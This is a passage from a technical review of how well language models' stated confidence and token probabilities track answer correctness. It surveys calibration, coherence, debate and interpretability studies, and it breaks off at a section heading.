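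Seo and colleagues then trained three small open models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, rewarding them for giving the two answers different ratings. On trivia questions, AUROC rose from 0.52–0.56 to 0.75–0.77, and confidence now fell when padding replaced the answer. Merely telling the models to consider their answers raised AUROC to 0.60 at best. The training requires access to the weights, so outsiders can't apply it in this form to a closed model.

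There is less evidence on this point for closed models. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured sensitivity by checking whether confidence differed more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On a scale where 0 means no extra difference, stated confidence scored 0.03 on science questions and 0.07 on questions about less familiar facts. P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, scored 0.18 and 0.25. These figures average all eleven models, so they don't show how GPT-4o did.

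Good results in ordinary accuracy tests can't settle the matter. Xia and colleagues simulated questions whose difficulty varied evenly from trivial to impossible, and a score that equaled the chance of success on each question but ignored the answer. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83. The AUROC follows from simple calculus. The scores of right answers have density $2c$, and the proportion of wrong answers scoring below $c$ is $2c - c^2$, so

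$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 2c\,(2c - c^2)\,dc = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

That is slightly above the AUROC of 0.806 that Cacioli measured for Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 33 models. That score doesn't show whether Opus takes its answers into account, though it may well do so. A researcher could test this through the API by asking Opus to rate several answers to the same question.

### Opposition and new evidence

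Each round of a debate gives a model new grounds for its confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, argue policy questions against each other in 60 debates. After each of three speeches, each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

Exactly one side wins a debate, so calibrated estimates of the chance of winning should average 50% over all the debaters. The actual average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were at least 75%. Each model had access to its own closing speech but not its opponent's, which could explain why both sides were sometimes optimistic but can't justify an average of 83%.

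When models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence in winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence began at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%. o3-mini's opening estimates had averaged 70% under the earlier prompt, but all twelve were exactly 50% under the new one. The models evidently took the number from the prompt, though they could already have inferred it from the earlier prompt, which told them that their opponents were equally capable.

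Prasad and Nguyen asked for these numbers as bets and told the models to think of them in dollars, so some of the excess may reflect a willingness to bet rather than a belief about the odds. They also compared the bets with the models' private explanations. Fewer than half of the explanations contained a number, and 9% to 20% of those numbers did not match the bet, depending on the version of the experiment.

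Confidence also changes when another system makes a claim. An exploratory analysis in *The Civilization Framework* (2026) examined AI agents that recorded an answer and then received a claim from another agent. When their means of verification were restricted, their confidence rose by an average of 29.2 points in the 81 cases where they changed their answer and by 10.6 points in the 128 where they kept it. With full verification, it rose by 3.2 points in the 205 cases where they kept their answer. Confidence in kept answers thus rose less with better checking, the opposite of what one would expect, although the agents may have started out less sure when they could check less.

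*OptimismBench* (2026) tested how closed models revise their estimates of events. Adding one favorable sentence raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, and adding an unfavorable one lowered them by 7 to 10. The total swing was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. These shifts aren't necessarily mistakes, because a sentence of context can be real evidence and there is no agreed figure for how much it should change an estimate.

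The direction of a change is easier to judge, because an event's probability should not fall as the evidence for it gets stronger. *OptimismBench* tested this on 96 items with five models, including Gemini Flash 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found reversals at rates of 27% to 47%. The models were estimating the probability of events, not rating their own answers, but the results are among the most direct evidence that closed models' stated probabilities can fail to follow the evidence in the prompt.

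### Probabilities that should fit together

Researchers can also ask a model logically related questions and check whether its answers are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a claim is supported and 0.6 that it isn't. Someone betting at those prices would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is supported and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it isn't. The two tickets would cost $1.30 and pay $1 in total, so the bettor would lose 30 cents whether or not the claim is supported.

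In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested two models: Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. They used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For each label, they asked in separate requests whether it applied ($s$) and whether it did not apply ($n$). The violation is $|s + n - 1|$, which is 0 for a coherent pair.

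| Source of the probability | Average violation | "Yes" to both, of 480 pairs | "No" to both, of 480 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, returned by the API | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, first token of the answer | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, stated by the model | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

Random variation between identical requests would explain a violation of only about 0.013 for Jev. Its larger violations involved groups of labels. Its probabilities for the three labels should add up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.14 and exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 items. When asked whether either of two labels applied, Jev gave a probability that averaged 0.137 less than the sum of its probabilities for the two.

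Other closed models have done well on simple checks. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its negation were almost perfectly consistent. In *OptimismBench*, the five models made the mistake of giving two events together a higher probability than one of them alone in only 0% to 10% of cases.

Success on a familiar problem can be misleading, however. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The job alone can't be less likely. Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs with the original wording and wrongly in all 500 with an edited version. Its average probability for the correct answer was about 90% with the original wording and 2.5% with the edited one. The original comes from well-known psychology experiments, so Jev may have learned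 the answer to that problem.

Coherent numbers don't have to reflect certainty either. Li and colleagues point out that a system could pass all their checks without using the item, by giving every label a probability of 1/3 and every negation 2/3. Qwen's stated probabilities were 0.95 or 0.05 in 70% of cases, and those two values add up to 1 regardless of the model's certainty.

A model asked for the probabilities of an event and its negation can also make them add up to 1 by estimating one and subtracting it from 1. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) tested Gemma, an open model, on dice rolls. When one prompt asked for both probabilities and told the model to reason first, they almost always added up to 1. They were also more accurate than probabilities from separate prompts, so the reasoning did more than make the two numbers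 add up to 1.

### The comparison with people

One could reply to these experiments that human confidence has similar flaws and is still useful. Psychologists have found that the number of points on a rating scale affects how reliable people's ratings are. People also tend to give three or more competing explanations probabilities that add up to more than 1, as Jev did. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that language models' judgments often broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, college debaters were also overconfident, putting their average chance of winning at 65%.

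The resemblance is only partial. People usually give "A or B" a higher probability than "not C", even when the two mean the same thing, but Jev and Qwen did the reverse. The college debaters' estimates also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with about 8 for the models' opening estimates. Prasad and Nguyen take this as a sign that people adjust more to the situation, although a wide spread could also come from poor judgment.

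The reply does show that a score can be useful even if it depends on wording. A company can still set a cutoff from test results, but it has to repeat the tests if it changes the prompt or the scale. Jev's probabilities for the same label differed by an average of 0.09 between a yes-or-no question and a choice among three labels, and its developer advises against using a cutoff from one format in the other.

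People's confidence ratings also change with the wording of a question, and they can be misleading for the same reasons as a model's. The similarity is therefore no reason to treat a model's number as a report of its certainty. It also does not excuse a score that does not depend on the answer, because no adjustment can separate "Canberra" from "Sydney" if both get 95%.

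## Comparisons of stated confidence with token probabilities

Stated scores shift with the scale and the wording of a prompt, but this does not show that token probabilities measure a model's true certainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that token probabilities have the advantage of existing by construction, whereas a model states its confidence only if someone asks for it. Studies that compare the two disagree about which is better, partly because they obtained the token probabilities in different ways.

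### Early results

The evidence for using token probabilities comes largely from models that had only been pretrained. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They labelled the options in the prompt with letters and recorded the probability of each letter as the next token. The largest models were well calibrated on many sets of questions, even on logic problems that were hard for them.

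This result depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. They also consider it crucial that the prompt list the options, because otherwise the probability would be split between equivalent answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, was poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples.

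OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar test on part of MMLU, using the logprobs of the letters A to D. The pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

Answers given the same probability can also differ in accuracy from one model to another. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on medical licensing questions. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers that GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

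### Stated confidence against sampled answers

Later in 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the "conditional probabilities" of post-trained models. Many of these models' APIs didn't return logprobs, so the team instead asked each question ten times, used a GPT model to decide which answers meant the same thing, and took the share of the most common answer. Their "conditional probabilities" are therefore agreement scores. The table shows ECE for these scores and for a single guess with a stated probability.

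| Model | Trivia, agreement | Trivia, stated | Science, agreement | Science, stated | Misconceptions, agreement | Misconceptions, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
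| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 comparisons. It did better in only eight on a measure of how accurate the most confident answers were, so its advantage was mostly in the level of the scores rather than their ranking. The form of the request could also reverse the result. On the science questions, GPT-3.5's stated confidence did worse than agreement when the model gave its number in a second turn.

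The sampling settings may have made some of the agreement scores too high. Tian and colleagues kept the default settings of the closed models, which for Claude included a top-p of 0.7. Claude therefore sampled each token only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities added up to at least 70%. If "Canberra" had a probability of 0.72, Claude would write it in all ten runs, and the agreement score would be 1.

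More recent comparisons have had mixed results. Michael and colleagues had token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models, and on these models stated confidence usually had the lower ECE. Their prompts asked for written reasoning before the answer, which tends to push the answer's token probability toward 1. OpenAI's API also returned only the five most likely tokens, so the researchers assigned any missing option a probability of zero.

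In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for logprobs. The comparison was uneven because the researchers had first recalibrated the logprob scores. Adding stated confidence to logprobs still improved predictions of when a model would decline to answer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which stated confidence usually did worse than token probabilities for models trained by reinforcement learning.

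### One answer after three different prompts

Kim and Kang reviewed twelve studies that compare stated confidence with a score based on probabilities or sampling. Of the fifteen methods used in these studies, nine took the probability or sampling score from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and six took it from a prompt that did. The studies didn't fully specify the prompt for four of the fifteen methods. To find out how much this choice of prompt matters, Kim and Kang varied only whether the prompt asked for confidence.

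They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia, science, common misconceptions and MMLU. This gave 20 combinations of model and dataset, each with 734 to 1,155 questions. The prompt, taken from Tian and colleagues, asked for a guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang kept each guess, its stated probability and the verdict on whether it was right. They then computed the token confidence of the same guess after three different texts:

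- the question followed by "Answer:", with the guess at the start of the model's reply
- the question alone, with "Answer:" and the guess in the model's reply
- the original prompt, with "Guess:" and the guess in the model's reply, as when the model first produced it

For a metric $M$, such as ECE, the gap between the two kinds of score is

$$g = M(\text{stated}) - M(\text{token})$$

The stated scores are the same in every version, so they cancel out when one gap is subtracted from another:

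$$g_{\text{original}} - g_{\text{bare}} = M(\text{token, bare}) - M(\text{token, original})$$

Any change in the gap therefore comes from the token scores alone. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

| | Token confidence, bare question | Token confidence, original prompt | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 | 0.433 |
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

The average ECE of token confidence hardly changed only because large changes in opposite directions canceled out. The ECE gap changed by an average of 0.287 within each combination, almost as much as its average size after the bare question (0.304). The score with the lower ECE changed in eight of the 20 combinations, counting only reversals that the confidence intervals supported.

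Whether token confidence was better calibrated after the original prompt depended on accuracy. Token confidence was much higher after that prompt, which improves calibration if a model gets 80% of its answers right and worsens it if the model gets 30% right. Calibration was better after the original prompt in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those with accuracy below 50%.

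AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so higher scores can't explain its change. In all 20 combinations, token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better after the original prompt than after the bare question. On average, stated confidence did this better than token confidence after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt. Which of the two was better again depended on the prompt in eight combinations.

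Most of this change came from the instruction to give only a short guess, while the request for a probability had almost no effect on the ranking. This is probably because chat models often answer a bare question with a full sentence, so the probability that a model will begin with "Canberra" depends partly on how likely it is to give a one-word answer. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. Both multiple-choice prompts asked for only a letter, and the ECE gap changed by less than 0.06 for four of the five models.

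The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, one with 72 billion parameters. In the pretrained versions of the original five models, the ECE gap changed about half as much.

Recalibration doesn't solve the problem, because a correction fitted to scores taken after one text fails on scores taken after the other. For scores taken after the bare question, a correction fitted to scores from that same setup gave a Brier score of 0.196, but one fitted to scores taken after the original prompt gave about 0.32. This is worse than the 0.25 that results from giving every answer a confidence of 50%.

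### Supplied answers

Kim and Kang also tested how stated confidence depends on the answer. They wrote an answer after "Guess:" themselves and had the model fill in only the probability.

| Answer | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|
| The model's own, when right | 0.913 |
| The model's own, when wrong | 0.813 |
| The dataset's reference answer | 0.821 |
| Another model's wrong answer | 0.761 |
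| The right answer to an unrelated question | 0.183 |

The last row shows that confidence fell when the answer was absurd. It did not fall as much when the error was plausible. These averages come from different sets of questions, but Kim and Kang also compared answers to the same question. On average, the reference answer got only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. It scored higher in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%.

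If ties count as half, as in AUROC, the right answer scored higher in 55% of these pairs, compared with the ordinary AUROC of 0.702. The questions in the pairs were harder than average, which may explain some of the difference. But one would also expect such a difference if much of the ordinary AUROC came from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

Stated confidence depended more on an answer's wording than on whether it was correct. The trivia dataset lists several accepted forms of each answer. When the main form differed from the first alternative, the models gave the main form 0.152 more confidence, although both were correct. When Kim and Kang used the first alternative as the correct answer, the models gave it slightly less confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The main form was usually closer to the models' own answers, so stated confidence may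 partly reflect familiarity with the wording.

### Why a token probability is not certainty about a claim

Even with a fixed prompt, a model splits probability among different wordings of the same claim. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada" because "U.S. of A." is a rare way to write the right answer.

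*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition can't change which option ranks first if all the unlisted strings together have less probability than the difference between the top two options. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, and other strings have the remaining 0.15. The first option stays ahead because 0.15 is less than the difference of 0.35. But the total probability of the claim it expresses could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.75, depending on how much of the 0.15 belongs to strings that mean the same thing.

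Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, avoid the problem by adding up the probabilities of all the strings $z$ with the same meaning $m$:

$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_{z\,:\,\text{meaning}(z) = m} P(z \mid x)$$

They estimated this sum by sampling 50 answers to each question $x$ and grouping them by meaning. In more than 650 tests, pretrained models, even small ones, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence.

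Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the way pretraining penalizes errors. Suppose a model gives an answer a total probability of 70%, across all its wordings, on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its penalty by lowering the probability of every wording, so pretraining should remove the mismatch. This works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give that answer.

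On grade-school math problems, pretrained models that wrote out their working before answering were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of their sampled answers.

Token confidence also depends on how long the answer is. Suppose a model states someone's year of birth in a sentence of eleven tokens, in which the year has a probability of 0.30 and each of the other ten tokens has 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.89, so the sentence looks nearly certain, but the year alone would have scored 0.30. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.27, which avoids this problem, but it penalizes long answers.

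Post-training changes the token probabilities themselves. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: one that was only pretrained, one that was then trained on examples of good responses, and one that was also trained on preferences between responses. The third was the least well calibrated. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, which Kadavath and colleagues attribute to this training concentrating probability on the behavior that earns the most reward.

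Some of this damage is reversible. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of their post-trained models on three sets of questions. With two options, the correction is

$$p' = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 2.5$, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86, and 0.90 becomes 0.71. The order of the scores stays the same, so the correction can't make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A user also needs graded answers to choose the temperature. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a temperature can't fix. Reasoning models add a further problem, since the probability of an answer is conditional on the hidden reasoning that came before it.

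### Weighting the digits of a stated score

Token probabilities can also refine stated confidence instead of replacing it. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-32B to classify texts and state its confidence. On one set of film reviews, the model used only eight different values, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%.

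With so many ties, a user has few cutoffs to choose from. Withholding the least confident 23.6% of answers left 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next cutoff withheld 39.7% and raised accuracy to 98.7%, so a user who needed 98% had to withhold another 16% of all answers.

When a model writes "95%", the text doesn't show how close it came to writing something else. Merdjanovska and colleagues use the probability of every digit that could have appeared in each position:

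$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \, P(\text{tens} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \, P(\text{units} = d)$$

Suppose a model writes "95%" for two answers. For the first, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.95 and 8 with probability 0.05. For the second, those probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. In both cases, the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Weighting each digit by its probability gives scores of 89.5 + 4 = 93.5 and 87 + 4 = 91, so the answers are no longer tied.

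The formula needs logprobs because the reply contains only the digits the model chose. On the film reviews, the formula produced 630 different scores instead of eight, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by withholding 28.1% of the answers. The table shows averages over four classification tasks. The third column is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a user withholds more of the least confident ones.

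| Score | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy as answers are withheld | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence, weighted digits | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7 |
| Average of four stated scores | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 6.8 |

AUROC rose by only 0.009 and ECE hardly changed, so the digit probabilities added little information about which answers were wrong. Their main benefit is a finer choice of cutoffs. Someone without logprobs can get much of that benefit by asking for the confidence score several times and averaging the results, at about four times the cost.

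The formula is also an approximation, because the units digit depends on the tens digit. Suppose a model is equally likely to write 85 or 90, so that its average score is 87.5. If it writes "90", the API shows an even split between 8 and 9 for the tens digit and a near-certain 0 for the units digit, so the formula gives 85. If it writes "85", the formula gives 90.

The method requires each digit to be a separate token, so it would need changes for models that write "95" as one token. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a simpler version that needs only one digit. It averages the interval midpoints for the ten digits that could follow "0.", from 0.05 to 0.95, weighting each midpoint by its digit's probability.

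Merdjanovska and colleagues assume that the plain and weighted scores measure the same underlying belief. But the formula uses the probabilities of the digits in the reported number, not the probability of the answer. The weighted score estimates the average number a model would write if it repeated its rating many times, so it will be too high if the model tends to overstate its confidence.

### What a user of a closed model can infer

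Kim and Kang tested no closed models, so the size of the effect could be quite different in GPT-5.4 or Gemini. But closed models share its cause, because every language model computes a token's probability from the text before it.

Outsiders can't repeat the full experiment on most closed models because it requires the probability of a chosen answer after a chosen text. OpenAI's chat API provides that probability only if the answer is among the likely tokens it lists, as the letters of multiple-choice options often are.

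When an API returns logprobs, they come from the prompt that produced the answer. In the open models, token confidence measured this way separated right answers from wrong ones well, so developers whose model returns logprobs have good reason to compare them with stated confidence on graded questions. They would have to repeat the comparison after changing the prompt, because even an instruction to answer briefly can change which score is better.

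The 2023 comparison by Tian and colleagues is more relevant to models that return no logprobs than its terminology suggests, because both of its scores came from text alone. It shows that stated confidence can be better calibrated than agreement among ten samples, but the models it tested are now several generations old. The good calibration of pretrained models is less relevant, because customers rarely have access to those versions.

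A difference between stated confidence and token probability doesn't show that a model is misreporting its certainty. If a model states 90% and its answer has a token probability of 0.6, the stated number may be too high, or other wordings of the same answer may account for most of the remaining 0.4. If it states 70% after a long chain of reasoning and the answer's tokens have a probability of 0.99, the stated number may well be the better guide to whether the answer is right.

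## Studies of stated confidence inside open models

Researchers have examined the calculations inside open models that produce stated confidence to find out what it is based on. Their conclusions from 2026 seem to conflict, with some describing stated confidence as a real evaluation of the answer and others as a number with little connection to the model's accuracy.

### Probes, steering and patching

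A model processes each token in a series of layers, and at every layer the token has several thousand activations, $h$. A linear probe's estimate, $\hat{y}$, is a weighted sum of them:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on one set of questions and test them on another. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it.

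Steering tests whether activations affect the output. While the model is running, researchers add a vector $v$ to its activations, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

To steer confidence, researchers usually compute the steering vector $v$ from the difference between the model's average activations when it states high confidence and when it states low confidence.

In patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another. For example, they might garble the answer in the prompt, restore the original activations at a single token, and see whether the original confidence returns. Both methods need a control, because a large enough disturbance can change any output. A common control is to make the same change at a neighboring token.

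### A signal that forms after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a team at Google DeepMind investigated when a model works out the confidence it states. The team mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The prompt contained a trivia question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break, an instruction to choose one of ten phrases from "no chance" to "almost certain", and finally "Confidence:".

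At each token, a model like Gemma can use only the text up to that point. Its activations at the line break therefore can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. If Gemma computed its confidence only after that request, the line break would hold no confidence signal to steer.

Steering at the line break raised and lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

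Patching gave a similar result. When the team replaced the answer's tokens with averages, Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the line break's activations in one layer recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring those of the next token recovered none. When the team copied line-break activations from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, Gemma's confidence on the second question fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same.

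To trace the route, the researchers blocked links between tokens in a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the link from the line break to the final colon changed the digit in about 21% of cases. Blocking the colon's links from the question or the answer changed it in about 10%, no more than blocking a control link. Gemma evidently gathers the signal from the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it later. The prompt's first sentence introduces an answer from earlier, which hints at a review, but it doesn't mention confidence.

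The signal also contains information beyond the logprobs. Six summaries of the answer's logprobs, including their mean and minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained another 38%. Steering just before the answer, where Gemma computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, had no effect on the rating. The team concludes that stated confidence reflects "automatic, sophisticated self-evaluation".

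"Sophisticated" is a stronger description than these results support. The 38% is variance in the stated score and does not measure whether the answers were right. The extra signal could include the familiarity of the topic, the type of answer or a habit of choosing certain phrases. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the mean logprob of the answer, so even with the extra signal it was no better than the logprob at separating right answers from wrong ones.

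The researchers found the signal in the same place in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. But erasing the signal at the line break did not change Magistral's rating, probably because the model's written reasoning carried the same information, and more of it toward the end.

### Accuracy and stated confidence in separate directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared models' stated confidence with their success rates. They sampled 50 answers to each question from Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer, predicted the success rate with a correlation of 0.80.

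They trained another probe to predict stated confidence and compared the weights of the two probes, $u$ and $w$, using the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot w}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer, which is about what two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would give.

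Two quantities can be correlated even when their directions are at right angles. The axes on a chart of height and weight are at right angles, yet taller people tend to be heavier. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of directions. The strongest correlation between accuracy and confidence signals was 0.40 in one layer and between 0.23 and 0.36 in most others. When they removed ten accuracy directions from the activations, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. The two signals overlap a little, but much less than they would if the stated number were a report of the expected success rate.

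Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to express it. "Knowledge" may be too strong a word, because the probe learned from graded answers and may owe some of its success to signs that a question is difficult. The same problem affected the probes of Ghosh and colleagues.

The relation between confidence and accuracy also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar computed a new confidence direction by subtracting the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and computed a new accuracy direction the same way. When the model only had to rate its chance of solving a problem, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26. When the prompt also asked for a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging the chance of success.

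The prompt printed in the paper doesn't fit that explanation well. It asks the model to rate its confidence before solving the problem, so the model has written no reasoning when it gives the rating. Solving the problem therefore cannot have changed the activations, though the instruction to solve it may have. The figures also depend on the method. For the rating-only prompt, subtracting averages gave a cosine of up to 0.26, while comparing probe weights gave less than 0.04.

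Llama's average stated confidence on math problems was 45% without steering and ranged from 18% to 86% as the strength of steering along the confidence direction varied. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose a strength for each question, which lowered ECE on math from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral. The useful estimate came from the probe, and steering only made the model state it, so anyone able to run this procedure could report the probe's estimate directly.

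### Components that raise the score

In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Zhao, He and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They worked mainly with two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and measured how the logits for high numbers changed relative to those for low numbers.

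The correct answer sharply lowered the model's confidence in some cases and raised it in others. Zhao and colleagues searched for the responsible components using only the cases where confidence fell, and found a small set, mostly in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components for one set of trivia questions were also among the top ten for the two other question sets. Removing 3,000 of the model's roughly 528,000 internal connections eliminated 75% to 79% of its preference for high numbers.

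These components respond to whether the answer is the model's own, and hardly at all to whether it is correct. For example, Qwen answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The researchers replaced this in turn with the correct answer, "politician", and with "political leader", "priest" and "board game". Averaged over many questions, the logit difference fell by 8.5 for the correct answer, 8.2 for a synonym, 7.7 for a plausible wrong answer and 8.7 for an unrelated one.

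The choice of cases limits this result. The researchers selected questions on which the correct answer lowered confidence, so a large drop was expected, at least for that answer. When they repeated the search on cases where the correct answer raised confidence, none of the top ten components were the same. Qwen may therefore have other components that respond to correctness, which the main analysis would have missed.

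Steering the ten leading components reduced ECE, in some cases by more than 90%. But ECE doesn't measure ranking, and Zhao and colleagues report no AUROC. The Brier score offers a partial check. The last column of the table shows the Brier score Qwen would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| Question set | ECE, before | ECE, best steering | Brier, before | Brier, best steering | Brier, constant score |
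|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (trivia) | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| NQOpen (search questions) | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.485 | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.263 | 0.234 |

The constants are based on accuracies of about 17%, 21% and 62.5%, derived from Qwen's average confidence and ECE. Steering did slightly better than the constant on two sets and worse on MMLU, so most of the improvement came from lowering the scores. Steering may also have improved their ranking, but these figures can't show that.

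Llama's results on PopQA look even better, with ECE falling from 0.570 to about 0.02. Its Brier score in the best-calibrated settings was between 0.161 and 0.163. If Llama got about 20% of the questions right, giving every answer a confidence of 20% would have produced a Brier score of 0.16, so the interventions may have given nearly every answer the same low score. A weaker setting had a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146), so it probably preserved some useful differences in confidence between answers.

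Rescaling the stated scores outside the model, using a standard method based on graded answers, gave a lower ECE than the best steering in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report. They present steering mainly as evidence about the mechanism.

### Certainty as the default

Evidence from another small model supports the idea of a built-in tendency toward high numbers. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short logic stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, so the model should be unsure whether the pencil is in the blue box.

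Qwen wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it answered in a sentence, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5. The researchers broke the model's calculations into many small features and found 20 that promoted words such as "might". Suppressing them reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the main certainty features changed nothing, which suggests Qwen expresses certainty unless something overrides it.

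Strengthening the 20 uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences and 30 of 82 failures to say "I don't know", but only one of 241 overconfident scores. In this model, the features that control hedging in words had almost no influence on the numeric scores.

The numerical prompt was ambiguous, however, because it requested the model's confidence "about the answer to the yes/no question". A 5 could reasonably mean certainty that the answer was unknown. The result also comes from one model with its reasoning turned off.

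### How far the findings conflict

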